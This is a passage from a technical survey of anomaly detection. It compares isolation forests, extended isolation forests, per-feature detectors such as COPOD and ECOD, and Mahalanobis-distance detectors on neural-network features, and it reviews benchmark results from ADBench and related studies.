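The eight training states from the halfspace depth example are enough to build a tree by hand. Suppose the first cut is at a speed of 0.5. The three faster states are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Their gaps range from 0 to 2, and the next cut among them, at a gap of 0.4, isolates (1, 0). A third cut, at a speed of 1.5, separates (1, 1) from (2, 2).

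The fast, close car at (2, −2) goes to the fast side and then to the small-gap side, so its path has two cuts, while the path of (2, 2) has three. With c(8) ≈ 3.44, this single tree gives the two cars scores of 0.67 and 0.55. The cut at 0.4 applies only to fast cars, so the tree uses both features together. Shuffling each feature separately would change this tree, because the fast cars would then have different gaps, but it would not change a COPOD detector.

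Each cut involves only one feature, so every region a tree forms is a box. The car at (2, −2) falls in the box with speed above 0.5 and gap below 0.4. *Functional Isolation Forest* (2019) points out that unions of boxes may poorly fit the ellipses of a normal distribution.

### How much of a combination the boxes capture

An idealised case with an exact solution shows how far straight cuts can go. Take 257 training states evenly spaced along the line from (−2, −2) to (2, 2), so that speed and gap always match, and let every tree grow on all of them until each state is alone. The average path lengths are:

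| State | Average path | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 10.9 | 0.48 |
| (1, 1) | 10.6 | 0.49 |
| (1, −1) | 7.9 | 0.59 |
| (2, 2) | 6.1 | 0.66 |
| (2, −2) | 6.1 | 0.66 |

The forest scores (1, −1) well above (1, 1), which no per-feature score could do here, since each feature is symmetric around zero. But it gives (2, −2) the same score as (2, 2), even though (2, 2) follows the pattern perfectly. A cut on either feature sends (2, 2) to the upper part of the line, while (2, −2) goes to the upper part on a speed cut and the lower part on a gap cut. The cuts fall evenly along the line, so both parts have the same distribution of sizes, and both states go through an average of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/256 ≈ 6.1 cuts.

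*Corrected mean depths and pairwise score fluctuations in isolation trees* (Jain, Seth and Tomar, 2026) calculates the average path length for a single feature whose values spread over a finite interval. With m training values, this length grows like 2 ln m for a value inside the interval, because cuts have to separate it from training values on both sides, and like ln m for a value at or beyond either end. The score stops rising beyond the highest training value, so a speed ten times the training maximum scores the same as one just above it.

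Unlike a range check, an isolation forest can detect a speed halfway between town and motorway speeds. Suppose 128 recorded speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and another 128 between 2 and 3. By the formulas of Jain and colleagues, a speed of 1.5 has an average path of about 7.1 cuts, compared with 10.1 for a speed in the middle of either group. In *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, Pelletier (2024) proves more generally that the method detects geometrically isolated points in a finite sample.

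### Low-score bands and ghost regions

*Extended Isolation Forest* (Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner, 2018) maps the score over the plane for simulated data with two features. In the simplest example, the data form one round cluster around (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The score should depend only on the distance from the centre, but the map has four bands of low scores extending from the cluster along the axes.

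The state (4, 0) lies in one of these bands. It is extreme in the first feature but central in the second, so cuts on the second feature leave it grouped with many training states and lengthen its path. The state (3, 3) is extreme in both features, so cuts on either one tend to leave it with few training states. The two states are about equally far from the centre, at distances of 4 and 4.2, but (4, 0) gets a lower anomaly score.

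With two clusters, around (0, 10) and (10, 0), the bands cross near (0, 0) and (10, 10). The scores there are so low that the map seems to show two more clusters, which Hariri and colleagues call "ghost" clusters, although no training state lies near either point. The point (0, 0) is a simple example of joint novelty because its first value is typical of one cluster and its second value is typical of the other.

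The ghosts appear because a point's distance from a cluster stops mattering after the first cut between the clusters. If that cut is on the first feature, (0, 0) stays with the cluster at (0, 10). Its second value is then below every other value in the group, so later cuts put it on the same side as a state just under the cluster's bottom edge, even though it is about ten units away.

A ghost region still gets a higher anomaly score than the centre of a real cluster, so an isolation forest may rank anomalies there correctly. In *RIFT*, Szalai and Horváth (2026) simulated two elongated clusters at right angles, with anomalies around two points. The isolation forest had a ROC-AUC of 0.995, compared with 0.324 for HBOS and 0.526 for ECOD, which are both per-feature detectors.

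### The extended isolation forest

Hariri and colleagues considered two remedies. The simpler one rotates each tree's sample by a random angle before building the tree. The bands then point in different directions from tree to tree, and averaging over the forest blurs them. However, each tree must store its rotation, and there is no obvious single way to choose a rotation for more than two features.

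They preferred to slant the cuts themselves. At each node, the extended isolation forest draws a random direction n, with one standard normal number per feature, and a random point p from the box around the node's training states. A state x goes to the left branch if

(x − p) · n ≤ 0

and to the right branch otherwise. With two features the cut is a slanted line through p, and with more it is a tilted plane. Setting all but one of the numbers in n to zero gives back a straight cut. Users can also choose a level in between, for example slanted cuts that involve only two or three features at a time.

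Because p can be anywhere in the box, a cut may pass through an empty corner and leave a branch with no training states. In the example of 257 states on a line, each cut has about an 11 per cent chance of separating (2, −2) from all the training states. A straight cut can never do this, because it always falls between two training values. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2022) report in *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* that a later variant removed empty branches as a defect. Arcudi, Ferreri and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Function Based Isolation Forest (FuBIF)* that these branches may instead help detect anomalies unlike anything in training.

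### Results on one cluster, two clusters and a sine wave

For each simulation, Hariri and colleagues trained both forests on 2,000 states, added 200 anomalies and scored all 2,200. Besides ROC-AUC, they report the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when most of the top-scoring states are anomalies.

| Data | ROC-AUC, straight | ROC-AUC, slanted | Precision–recall, straight | Precision–recall, slanted |
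|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 0.919 | 0.999 | 0.800 | 0.999 |
| Two clusters | 0.869 | 0.999 | 0.303 | 0.997 |
| Sine wave | 0.809 | 0.924 | 0.430 | 0.504 |

With slanted cuts, the bands and ghosts disappeared from the maps. The region directly between the two clusters also scored higher than the clusters, which it had not done with straight cuts.

On the sine wave, straight cuts gave low scores to one large rectangle, including the empty space between neighbouring crests. Slanted cuts followed the wave more closely, but the precision–recall figure rose only to 0.504, so many false alarms remained.

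Hariri and colleagues also measured how much the score varies among states at the same distance from the centre of the round cluster. These states are equally unusual, so any variation apart from sampling noise is an error of the method. Within about three standard deviations, the scores varied little for all the forests. Further out, where the anomalies are, the variance was much larger for straight cuts than for rotated trees or slanted cuts. With three and four features, the variance fell as the cuts involved more features.

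These simulations prove that straight cuts cause a bias, because the correct pattern of scores is known in advance. They don't show how often the bias matters in practice, because Hariri and colleagues designed the examples to display it, and a score map gives every part of the plane equal weight, even if real states never occur there.

Arcudi and colleagues built a more extreme test with six features. The normal states form a ball, and the anomalies lie along the axis of the first feature. After training on normal states only, the forest with straight cuts had an average precision of 0.06, worse than the 0.09 expected from random ranking. The forest with slanted cuts scored 1.00. A range check would catch any of these anomalies that lie beyond the ball, so the bands can hide marginal novelty as well as joint novelty.

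### Other ways to cut and score

Xu and colleagues show that because slanted cuts are still flat, no single cut, straight or slanted, can separate anomalies inside a ring of normal states from the ring. They also found that the extended forest's score contours remain wrinkled on the three data sets of Hariri and colleagues. *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (2025) concludes that the original isolation forest is less sensitive than nearest-neighbour distance to anomalies in the centre of the data.

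The deep isolation forest of Xu and colleagues passes the data through neural networks with random, untrained weights and makes straight cuts on the outputs. These cuts are curved in the original feature space, so they can expose the anomalies inside the ring, and they make the score maps smoother.

Szalai and Horváth removed the random cuts. With one feature, the average path length of a training value is a sum over the gaps between neighbouring values. Each gap contributes its length divided by the distance from the training value to the gap's far end. Their detector, RIFT, applies the same sum to the links of a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects all the training states. Its maps have no bands, but its average ROC-AUC on a large public benchmark was almost the same as the isolation forest's.

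*Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) draws some directions of its slanted cuts more often than others, so that a user can make the forest more sensitive to chosen features.

Ghost regions can remain even when cuts are chosen more carefully. *Revisiting randomized choices in isolation forests* (Cortes, 2021) shows them in SCiForest, which combines features at random and then searches for the cut that leaves the two sides most uniform.

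Another approach keeps the trees and changes the score. A cut that separates 1 per cent of the states from the rest is stronger evidence that those states are unusual if it falls halfway along a feature's range than if it falls near the end, but path length counts both as one cut. *Isolation forests* (Cortes, 2021) therefore divides each branch's share of the states by its share of the range and multiplies these ratios along the path. This raised the ROC-AUC of ordinary isolation forests from 0.705 to 0.841 on satellite image data, but lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.868 to 0.665 on forest cover data.

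### Where slanted cuts did not help

Hariri and colleagues report better results for slanted cuts on all five of their real data sets. On the satellite data, for example, the ROC-AUC rose from 0.714 to 0.778. The forest cover result is doubtful because its four figures are identical to those for the sine wave, probably through a copying error.

Cortes compared straight and slanted cuts on nine real data sets, using code from Hariri and colleagues. Slanted cuts raised the ROC-AUC on five and lowered it on four. It rose from 0.851 to 0.905 on the forest cover data but fell from 0.716 to 0.697 on the satellite data, which have 36 features. Cortes let each cut combine only two features, which may explain why the gain did not reappear on the satellite data.

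The largest loss was on thyroid records, from 0.830 to 0.741. A single feature separates most of the outliers there, so a straight cut on that feature works well and mixing in other features weakens it. Cortes's own version of the extended forest, which also rescales the features at every node, scored 0.821, so part of the loss may have come from the features' scales. Cortes still considers the extended forest the only variant tested that was consistently either better than the original or not much worse.

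The shape of the normal data matters too. Arcudi and colleagues found that slanted cuts raised average precision from 0.67 to 0.77 on heart records but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.39 on handwritten digits. They attribute the drop to the square shape of the digit data, which the boxes formed by straight cuts fit well.

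## Benchmark tests of per-feature and joint detectors

On public data, detectors that respond to combinations of features, such as isolation forests, nearest-neighbour scores and Mahalanobis distance, often do no better than detectors that score each feature separately. COPOD and ECOD, two per-feature detectors, each came first on average over 30 public data sets in the papers that introduced them. Larger benchmarks have since ranked both slightly lower. The ranking changes completely when researchers plant anomalies that break the relations between features but leave each feature's own distribution unchanged.

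### Results on public data

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) tested 14 unsupervised detectors on 57 data sets. Forty-seven are tables of measurements from fields such as medicine, finance and network security. The other ten began as images or text, which a neural network turned into 512 or 768 features. Each set has labelled anomalies, but the detectors did not use the labels. They trained with default settings on 70 per cent of the records, including anomalies, and then scored the remaining 30 per cent.

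In ADBench, no unsupervised detector was statistically better than the rest. The *Supplementary Material for ADBench* lists the result for every data set. Averaged over the 47 ordinary tables, the ROC-AUC is 0.76 for the isolation forest, 0.74 for both COPOD and ECOD, 0.70 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.61 for the local outlier factor (LOF). COPOD and ECOD, which score each feature separately, therefore have higher averages than nearest-neighbour distance and LOF, which are joint detectors.

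The two methods differed much more on some tables than these averages suggest. On a set of spoken vowels with 12 features, nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.97 and COPOD 0.53, barely better than guessing. On a set of web traffic with three features, COPOD scored 0.99 and nearest-neighbour distance 0.03, which means the latter ranked nearly every attack as more ordinary than nearly every normal record. Across the 47 tables, nearest-neighbour distance beat COPOD by more than 0.2 on four and lost by more than 0.2 on eight.

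Yue Zhao co-wrote ADBench and the COPOD and ECOD papers, so a comparison by a separate group is useful. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms on Real-world Data*, Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2024) tested 33 detectors on 52 data sets, many of them also in ADBench. They averaged each detector's ROC-AUC over a range of sensible settings, since a user without labels could not pick the best settings. They also dropped two data sets on which nearly every detector performed close to chance.

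They then grouped the remaining sets by which detectors did well on them. They called 17 sets "local" because these suited detectors that compare a state with its neighbourhood. They called another 32 "global" and left one set out of both groups. The table gives the mean ROC-AUC for seven of the detectors. The minimum covariance determinant is the robust form of Mahalanobis distance.

| Detector | All sets | "Local" sets | "Global" sets |
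|---|---|---|---|
| Extended isolation forest | 0.770 | 0.646 | 0.849 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | 0.762 | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| Isolation forest | 0.759 | 0.637 | 0.837 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.741 | 0.737 | 0.755 |
| COPOD | 0.729 | 0.561 | 0.831 |
| ECOD | 0.713 | 0.538 | 0.815 |
| LOF | 0.617 | 0.695 | 0.580 |

Across all the datasets, no detector was significantly better than COPOD or ECOD. On the "global" datasets, COPOD ranked fourth out of 33. On the "local" datasets, COPOD and ECOD both performed close to chance, and nearest neighbours did significantly better.

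Some of this contrast arises because Bouman and colleagues grouped the data sets by the detectors' own scores. But two variants of a handwriting data set, which other researchers had designed to contain local and global anomalies, fell into the expected groups. However one divides the groups, a sizeable minority of public data sets contain anomalies that per-feature scores can hardly detect.

### A rule that counts extreme values

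Röchner, Rothlauf and colleagues (2025), in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, made the same point with a deliberately crude detector called "Quantiles". For each feature, it finds the values that cut off the lowest and highest 5 per cent of the training data. It then scores each state by the share of its features outside those limits.

Another test compared the counting rule with four published detectors on the ADBench data sets, this time with training on normal records only. Two were recent neural-network methods, DTE and GoAD. The other two were older baselines, DeepSVDD, which is also a neural network, and the one-class support vector machine. The rule came second to DTE by average ROC-AUC rank, but none of its differences from the four detectors was statistically significant.

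In the speed and gap example, the limits are at about −1.64 and 1.64. The rule gives both (2, 2) and the fast, close car at (2, −2) a score of 1, and both (1, 1) and (1, −1) a score of 0. Röchner and colleagues point out that the rule also misses an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points. Because the rule ignores combinations, it could have placed second only if many of the labelled anomalies had extreme values in single features.

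Second place among these five detectors is a weaker result than it looks, because the comparison leaves out nearest neighbours and isolation forests, which usually do well on these data. It also includes DeepSVDD, which had the lowest ROC-AUC of the 14 detectors on many of the sets in the supplement to ADBench.

### Planted dependency anomalies

Public data sets mix different types of anomaly, usually without labels that distinguish them. Han and colleagues therefore made versions of the 47 tables in which they controlled the type of anomaly. They discarded the original anomalies, fitted a statistical model to the normal records, and generated new normal records and anomalies from it.

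To generate dependency anomalies, they modeled the data with a vine copula and a smoothed estimate of each feature's own distribution. They sampled normal states from the full model and made anomalies by drawing each feature independently from its estimated distribution. Each value in an anomaly is therefore as common as it would be in a normal state, and only the combination can be unusual. They left out the image and text datasets because fitting a vine copula to hundreds of features takes too much computation.

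The other three types came from simpler recipes:

- Global anomalies take each feature at random from a range 10 per cent wider than the observed one.
- Clustered anomalies come from the normal model with its mean multiplied by five, so they form a clump away from the data.
- Local anomalies come from the normal model with its covariance multiplied by five, so they scatter more widely around the same centres.

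Nearest-neighbour distance had the best average rank by ROC-AUC on dependency anomalies, followed by LOF. The supplement gives average scores for the planted anomalies as areas under the precision–recall curve. The first column of the table below gives the same measure for the original labelled anomalies, averaged over the 47 tables.

| Detector | Original | Global | Clustered | Local | Dependency |
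|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| LOF | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Isolation forest | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| COPOD | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| ECOD | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.15 |

The order in the last column is almost the reverse of that in the first. HBOS also scored 0.15 on dependency anomalies, so the three per-feature detectors ranked last of the 14. A random ranking scores about the share of anomalies in the data, which averages 12 per cent in the original tables. If the planted versions kept that share, COPOD and ECOD did barely better than chance.

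The isolation forest falls in between. This is consistent with the simulations, where straight cuts only partly captured combinations. Bouman and colleagues cite an earlier study of four detectors by Steinbuss and Böhm, in which LOF also did best on planted local and dependency anomalies.

Per-feature scores do well on the global anomalies, even though these also have independent features, because extreme values are more common in them than in ordinary data. For a normally distributed feature observed between −3 and 3, the recipe draws evenly from −3.3 to 3.3. About 39 per cent of those draws lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, compared with fewer than 5 per cent of ordinary values. An anomaly with ten features typically has about four such values, so adding up the per-feature tail scores is enough to find it.

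Han and colleagues also tested 16 detectors that learn from labelled examples. On the planted dependency anomalies, most of them did worse than nearest-neighbour distance, which uses no labels. The same happened with local and global anomalies, but not with clustered ones, where a few examples show what the rest look like. They attribute the worse results to incomplete labels, which cannot capture all the ways in which dependency, local and global anomalies differ from normal data. Labelled examples of some abnormal combinations may therefore not help a detector find others.

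### How odd the planted anomalies are

Values drawn independently sometimes form an ordinary combination by chance. In the speed and gap example, with correlation 0.9, about 59 per cent of states drawn this way would fall inside the ellipse that holds 97.5 per cent of ordinary states. The benchmark would still label these states as anomalies.

This limits how well any detector can perform. For these two features, the best possible score is the ratio of the two densities, which for these data is the copula's dependence term, and it would reach a ROC-AUC of only about 0.83. Mahalanobis distance with the true mean and covariance would reach 0.76. The sum of the squared standardised features, a typical per-feature score, would reach 0.56.

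The overlap shrinks quickly as more features are strongly related. With ten features and every correlation at 0.9, only about 1 per cent of the independent draws would fall inside the corresponding ellipsoid. Many real tables have weaker correlations, so the overlap in ADBench probably varies a lot between datasets. The overlap lowers the scores of good detectors, so it can't be why they overtook the per-feature ones.

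The near-failure of COPOD and ECOD follows almost directly from the test design, because the anomalies and the normal states have the same distribution in each feature. The more informative result is that detectors using only distances found many of these anomalies without modeling dependence between features.

That success may not carry over to real faults. An independent draw breaks every relation at once, whereas a fault may affect just one sensor, as in the sewer network that Pearson and colleagues studied. If one sensor in a hundred were faulty, the other 99 readings would only add noise to the nearest-neighbour distance. In tables with many related features, nearest neighbours would therefore detect the planted anomalies more easily than such faults. The normal states are also artificial and lack any relation that the vine failed to fit.

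### Time series with broken correlations

A separate comparison for time series found the same reversal. *Anomaly Detectors for Multivariate Time Series* (Wenig, Schmidl and Papenbrock, 2024) compared seven detectors designed for a single series with six designed for several series (channels) at once. The detectors were chosen from the best performers in an earlier evaluation.

A single-series detector could be applied to several channels in three ways. It could run on the sum of all channels, or on each channel separately, using either the highest or the average score at each moment. Summing combines the channels, but in a fixed way that ignores how they are related.

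The tests used 14 public datasets, including heart recordings, server logs and sensor readings from water plants. The single-series detectors had consistently better ROC-AUC and, on average, a better area under the precision–recall curve.

Wenig and colleagues then generated their own collection, CoMuT. It has 60 series of 10,000 time steps each, with three, five, seven or nine channels. The channels jump up and down together at random moments, some in the same direction and some in the opposite one. During an anomaly, a channel breaks this pattern. In one three-channel example, a channel jumps 40 steps late. Jumps are common in every channel, so the late one looks normal by itself. Summing the channels doesn't reveal the anomaly either, because two of the three cancel each other and the sum is another series of jumps.

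On CoMuT, the joint detectors did consistently better on both measures. The cleanest comparison is between two versions of k-means, which sorts short stretches of a series into clusters and scores each stretch by its distance from the nearest cluster centre. The average area under the precision–recall curve was 0.016 when k-means ran on each channel separately and kept the highest score, and 0.622 when it clustered all the channels together. The joint version's results varied widely between series, with a standard deviation of 0.244.

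The result on the public collections is harder to interpret because Wenig and colleagues kept only the best score that any detector in each family achieved on each series. The single-series family had seven detectors and three ways to apply them, which gave it up to 21 attempts, against six for the joint family. The best of 21 attempts tends to beat the best of six even if all of them are equally good. A user without labels also couldn't know which detector would score best on a given series.

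Failed runs tilted the comparison further towards the single-series detectors. Each run was limited to 60 gigabytes of memory and 12 hours. The single-series detectors produced results for 92 per cent of the series and the joint detectors for 64 per cent. Of the joint detectors' runs, 17 per cent failed with errors, 15 per cent ran out of memory and 4 per cent reached the time limit. On three of the 14 collections, no joint detector finished a single series. Engineers can't use a detector that runs out of memory, but such a failure doesn't show that the anomalies were visible in one channel.

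K-means avoids both problems, and its joint version did slightly better on the public data. Both versions finished on nine of the 14 collections, and the joint version scored higher on eight and tied on the ninth. The gaps were mostly small. The two largest were 0.337 against 0.464 and 0.381 against 0.506, both within one standard deviation. The single-series family's win must therefore have come from its other detectors, from the extra attempts, or from both.

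### Why the two kinds of test disagree

The usual explanation is that most labelled anomalies in public data are extreme in at least one feature. Wenig and colleagues checked this for Genesis, a collection with one series of 18 channels and two anomalies. Both anomalies appear in four channels, as a flat stretch at an unusually low value in two and as odd single points in the other two. A detector using any one of those four channels could find both anomalies.

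The way researchers build such data sets makes this likely. Many began as classification problems, and someone later labeled the largest class normal and a smaller one anomalous. Patients with a disease, or images of a different object, will often differ from the normal class in several measurements, and some of those measurements will fall far outside its range.

Still, this is mostly an inference from how the detectors score. None of these benchmarks reports how many labelled anomalies lie outside the normal range of at least one feature, though this would be easy to count. Bouman and colleagues distinguish univariate anomalies from multivariate or dependency anomalies, but they could not find that distinction in their results, only the one between local and global datasets. They write that "very little is known" about which types of anomaly the common benchmarks contain.

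Joint detectors also lose on public data for a second reason, which has little to do with combinations. In most of these tests the detector trains on data that include the anomalies, and anomalies that clump together have close neighbours, so a nearest-neighbour detector scores them as normal. This probably explains why nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.03 on the web traffic. The planted clusters had the same effect, with a score of 0.49 for nearest neighbours and 0.91 for COPOD.

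Han and colleagues tested the effect of clumped anomalies by duplicating them. When each anomaly appeared six times, the median ROC-AUC of the unsupervised detectors fell by about 16 per cent. Isolation forests and the minimum covariance determinant are joint methods that resist clumps better, and both outperformed COPOD and ECOD on the data sets of Bouman and colleagues. The apparent advantage of per-feature scoring over nearest neighbours may therefore come partly from coping better with anomalies in the training data.

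The distinction matters for an agent with a training log. If the log contains only ordinary operation, it holds no copies of a new state, so nearest-neighbour detectors lose much of that handicap. Röchner and colleagues used clean training data, and a per-feature rule still came second, but they did not test a nearest-neighbour detector. Their result supports the first explanation but does not rule out the second.

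### Benchmarks since 2025

Röchner and colleagues argue that a single average over many unrelated data sets can hide progress, because a new detector may be much better at one type of anomaly and still look mediocre overall. They propose a dozen or more "scenarios", each with its own type of anomaly, type of data and measure of success. One is for self-driving cars, where a detector would have to work in real time on a stream of sensor data and grade the severity of unexpected events, since the car might ignore a mild one and brake for a serious one.

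Some newer work already separates the types. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Voronoi Ensembles for Anomaly Detection*, test their detector, SVEAD, on global, local and dependency anomalies as well as on 45 data sets, where they report that it outperformed 12 others. SVEAD picks a random handful of training states as anchors and assigns every state to its nearest anchor. It then scores a state in three steps:

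1. Divide the state's distance from its anchor by the largest such distance in the same group.
2. Multiply the result by the group's average distance from the anchor, which is larger where data are sparse.
3. Average the scores over many random choices of anchors.

The distances use all features together, so an unusual combination of values can raise the score. The running time grows linearly with the number of records, while that of the usual LOF computation grows quadratically. The average advantage across the 45 public datasets does not show how much of the improvement came from detecting unusual combinations.

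Wenig and colleagues recommend running both kinds of detector, since single-series methods tend to be better at finding odd points and stretches within a channel. Adding a per-feature detector can take little extra running time, as HBOS, COPOD and ECOD were among the fastest of the 30 methods in ADBench.

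## Experiments with Mahalanobis detectors on neural-network features

A single pixel means little on its own, so distances between raw images make poor novelty scores. Researchers usually compute distances on a network's internal features instead, which are the numbers its hidden units output for a given input. There are often several hundred or a few thousand of these numbers, and the Mahalanobis distance applies to them just as it does to speed and gap.

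### One mean per class and a shared covariance matrix

A network trained to classify images tends to place each class in its own cluster of feature values. One ellipsoid around all the clusters would also cover the empty space between them. The detector that most later work builds on, from Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, gives each class its own mean:

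1. Run the training images through the network and record the features f(x) of each one.
2. Average the features within each class c to get the class mean μ_c.
3. Subtract from every image's features the mean of its class, and estimate one covariance matrix Σ from all these differences.
4. Score a new input by its squared distance to the closest class:

D²(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

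The full version also nudges the input towards its closest class before scoring it, and takes a weighted sum of the scores from several layers, with weights fitted by logistic regression. Many later studies leave out both steps and use only the last hidden layer.

The method assumes that each class's features follow a normal distribution. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the evidence for this is that assigning images to the closest class mean classifies them about as well as the network's output layer, or better. This is weak evidence, because the closest class can be the correct one even if the features are not normally distributed far from the means, where novel inputs lie.

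With 2,048 features, Σ has about 2.1 million distinct entries. Sharing one Σ across ten classes of 5,000 images each allows it to be estimated from 50,000 images instead of 5,000, but it requires assuming that every class's cluster has the same shape and orientation.

### Boxes around hidden units

A range check can also run on hidden units. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2020) presents a monitor that stores boxes for each class, bounded by the lowest and highest training values of each unit. After the network predicts a class, the monitor raises an alarm if the hidden values lie outside all of that class's boxes.

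Each class can have several boxes because a single box may be mostly empty. The monitor groups the training values of a class into clusters and draws a small box around each cluster. In the speed and gap example, splitting a thousand moments into a slow half and a fast half gives two boxes, one running from about −3 to 0.5 in both features and the other from about −0.5 to 3. The fast, close car at (2, −2) is outside both, although one large box would accept it.

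Even small boxes have empty corners. For example, the state (2, 0) is inside the fast box, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 21, which only about three in 100,000 ordinary states would reach. More clusters would shrink the corners further, but each box would be fitted to fewer examples and would reject more ordinary states.

*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) considered zonotopes and polyhedra, whose sides can slant to follow correlations, but kept boxes because they need little memory to store and little computation to build and check. Henzinger and colleagues found in experiments on common image benchmarks that boxes detected novel inputs effectively.

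### Two thousand features and too few images

*Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc, 2022) tests how much errors in the covariance matrix harm the Mahalanobis detector. In one simulation with two classes, 2,000 features and 1,000 training examples per class, the detector's ROC-AUC was about 0.50, no better than guessing, while the local outlier factor (LOF) scored above 0.80. With 10,000 examples per class, their scores were close.

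The smaller sample was an extreme case because a covariance matrix of 2,000 features has no inverse when it is estimated from only 2,000 examples in total.

Another simulation used a single class, again with 2,000 features, and novel states shifted by 8 along one axis. Maciejewski and colleagues conclude that the detector cannot tell these from new ordinary states when it is trained on 5,000 states. Their measure of separation, a t-statistic, rose from 39 to 154 with 50,000 training states, but it also grows with the number of test states, which they increased too. The two values correspond to ROC-AUCs of about 0.71 and 0.75, and the true covariance matrix would give only 0.76. Most of the difficulty therefore came from the 1,999 features in which the novel states looked ordinary.

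They also tested two real networks. One had 2,048 features and was trained on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. The other had 1,664 features and was trained on CIFAR-100, with 500 training images in each of 100 classes. The novel images were either photographs of house numbers or images from the other CIFAR dataset. The table gives the ROC-AUC.

| Score | CIFAR-10 network, house numbers | CIFAR-10 network, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 network, house numbers | CIFAR-100 network, CIFAR-10 |
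|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance to class mean | 0.930 | 0.874 | 0.752 | 0.733 |
| Variances only | 0.866 | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.698 |
| Covariance per class | 0.893 | 0.859 | 0.813 | 0.694 |
| Shared covariance | 0.911 | 0.782 | 0.818 | 0.657 |
| LOF | 0.930 | 0.872 | 0.835 | 0.734 |

Sharing the covariance matrix gave the lowest score in both tests of one CIFAR dataset against the other, even though it should reduce estimation error. Plain distance, which ignores correlation, did much better in those two tests. LOF was best or close to best in all four tests.

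### Sharing information between classes

Estimating a separate covariance matrix for every class takes too much data, but a single shared matrix may fit some classes badly. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) found that the covariance matrices of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet differ by more than sampling error can explain. The paper's hierarchical models estimate one matrix per class but pull it towards the average, by an amount determined from the data.

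One version estimates full covariance matrices. A second rotates the features to the main axes of the average within-class covariance, then estimates only a variance along each axis. It therefore still uses the average correlations, unlike a score that treats the original features separately. The third, "coupled" version adds a factor for each class that scales all of that class's variances together.

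They compared these models with the standard detector and with the relative Mahalanobis distance, which also fits one normal distribution to all classes together and subtracts the distance under it. This largely cancels out directions that do not help separate the classes. The CIFAR networks had 512 features and the ImageNet network had 768, with roughly 1,300 training images per ImageNet class. The scores are for novel images similar to the training images.

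| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Mahalanobis | 0.854 | 0.589 | 0.790 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.802 | 0.800 |
| Hierarchical, full matrices | 0.906 | 0.792 | 0.707 |
| Hierarchical, variances only | 0.891 | 0.792 | 0.806 |
| Hierarchical, coupled variances | 0.883 | 0.781 | 0.810 |

The best hierarchical model scored about 0.01 higher than the relative distance on two collections and 0.01 lower on the third. Subtracting the background distance had a much larger effect, raising the score on CIFAR-100 by 0.21.

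Full covariance matrices failed on ImageNet, where each class's matrix has about 295,000 entries to estimate. Linderman and colleagues tested smaller feature sets and found that detection with full matrices stopped improving beyond 128 features, which suggests overfitting. In two-feature simulations with 20 examples per class, full matrices gave the largest gains when the classes differed in shape.

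### Five examples per class

Better covariance estimates helped much more in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2023), a study of how a chatbot can detect kinds of requests it has not learned to handle. The researchers trained a language model with 768 features on only five or ten example requests per class, and repeated each experiment 20 times with new examples.

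One experiment separated the effect of the covariance matrix from that of the features. The network always learned from five examples per class, 60 in total. Estimating the covariance matrix from 30,000 examples instead of the same 60 raised the ROC-AUC from 0.85 to 0.99. With the threshold set to catch 95 per cent of unfamiliar requests, the share of ordinary requests wrongly flagged fell from 38 to 4 per cent. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples.

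A new chatbot does not have 30,000 examples, so they tried three corrections. One kept only the variances. The other two shrank the covariance matrix towards a multiple of the identity matrix, one with a fixed weight of 0.1 and one with the Ledoit–Wolf weight. These two gave nearly identical results, so the table shows only the fixed weight.

| Data set | Examples in total | Uncorrected | Variances only | Shrinkage |
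|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad classes | 15 | 0.714 | 0.948 | 0.949 |
| SNIPS, 5 classes | 25 | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.902 |
| ROSTD, 12 classes | 60 | 0.851 | 0.939 | 0.944 |
| CLINC150, 150 classes | 750 | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.948 |
| CLINC150, 150 classes | 1,500 | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.961 |

With the smallest samples, discarding all correlations between features worked about as well as shrinkage, so the gain came mainly from no longer inverting a noisy covariance estimate rather than from learning how the features vary together. With 1,500 examples, about twice the number of features, none of the corrections helped, and discarding the correlations did slightly worse than keeping them.

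### Features that collapse into a few directions

More data does not help if the network's features no longer contain the difference between familiar and novel inputs. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, using eight image collections that each cover one narrow domain, such as satellite photographs or microscope slides. They measured the effective rank of the features, which equals k if the variance is spread evenly over k directions.

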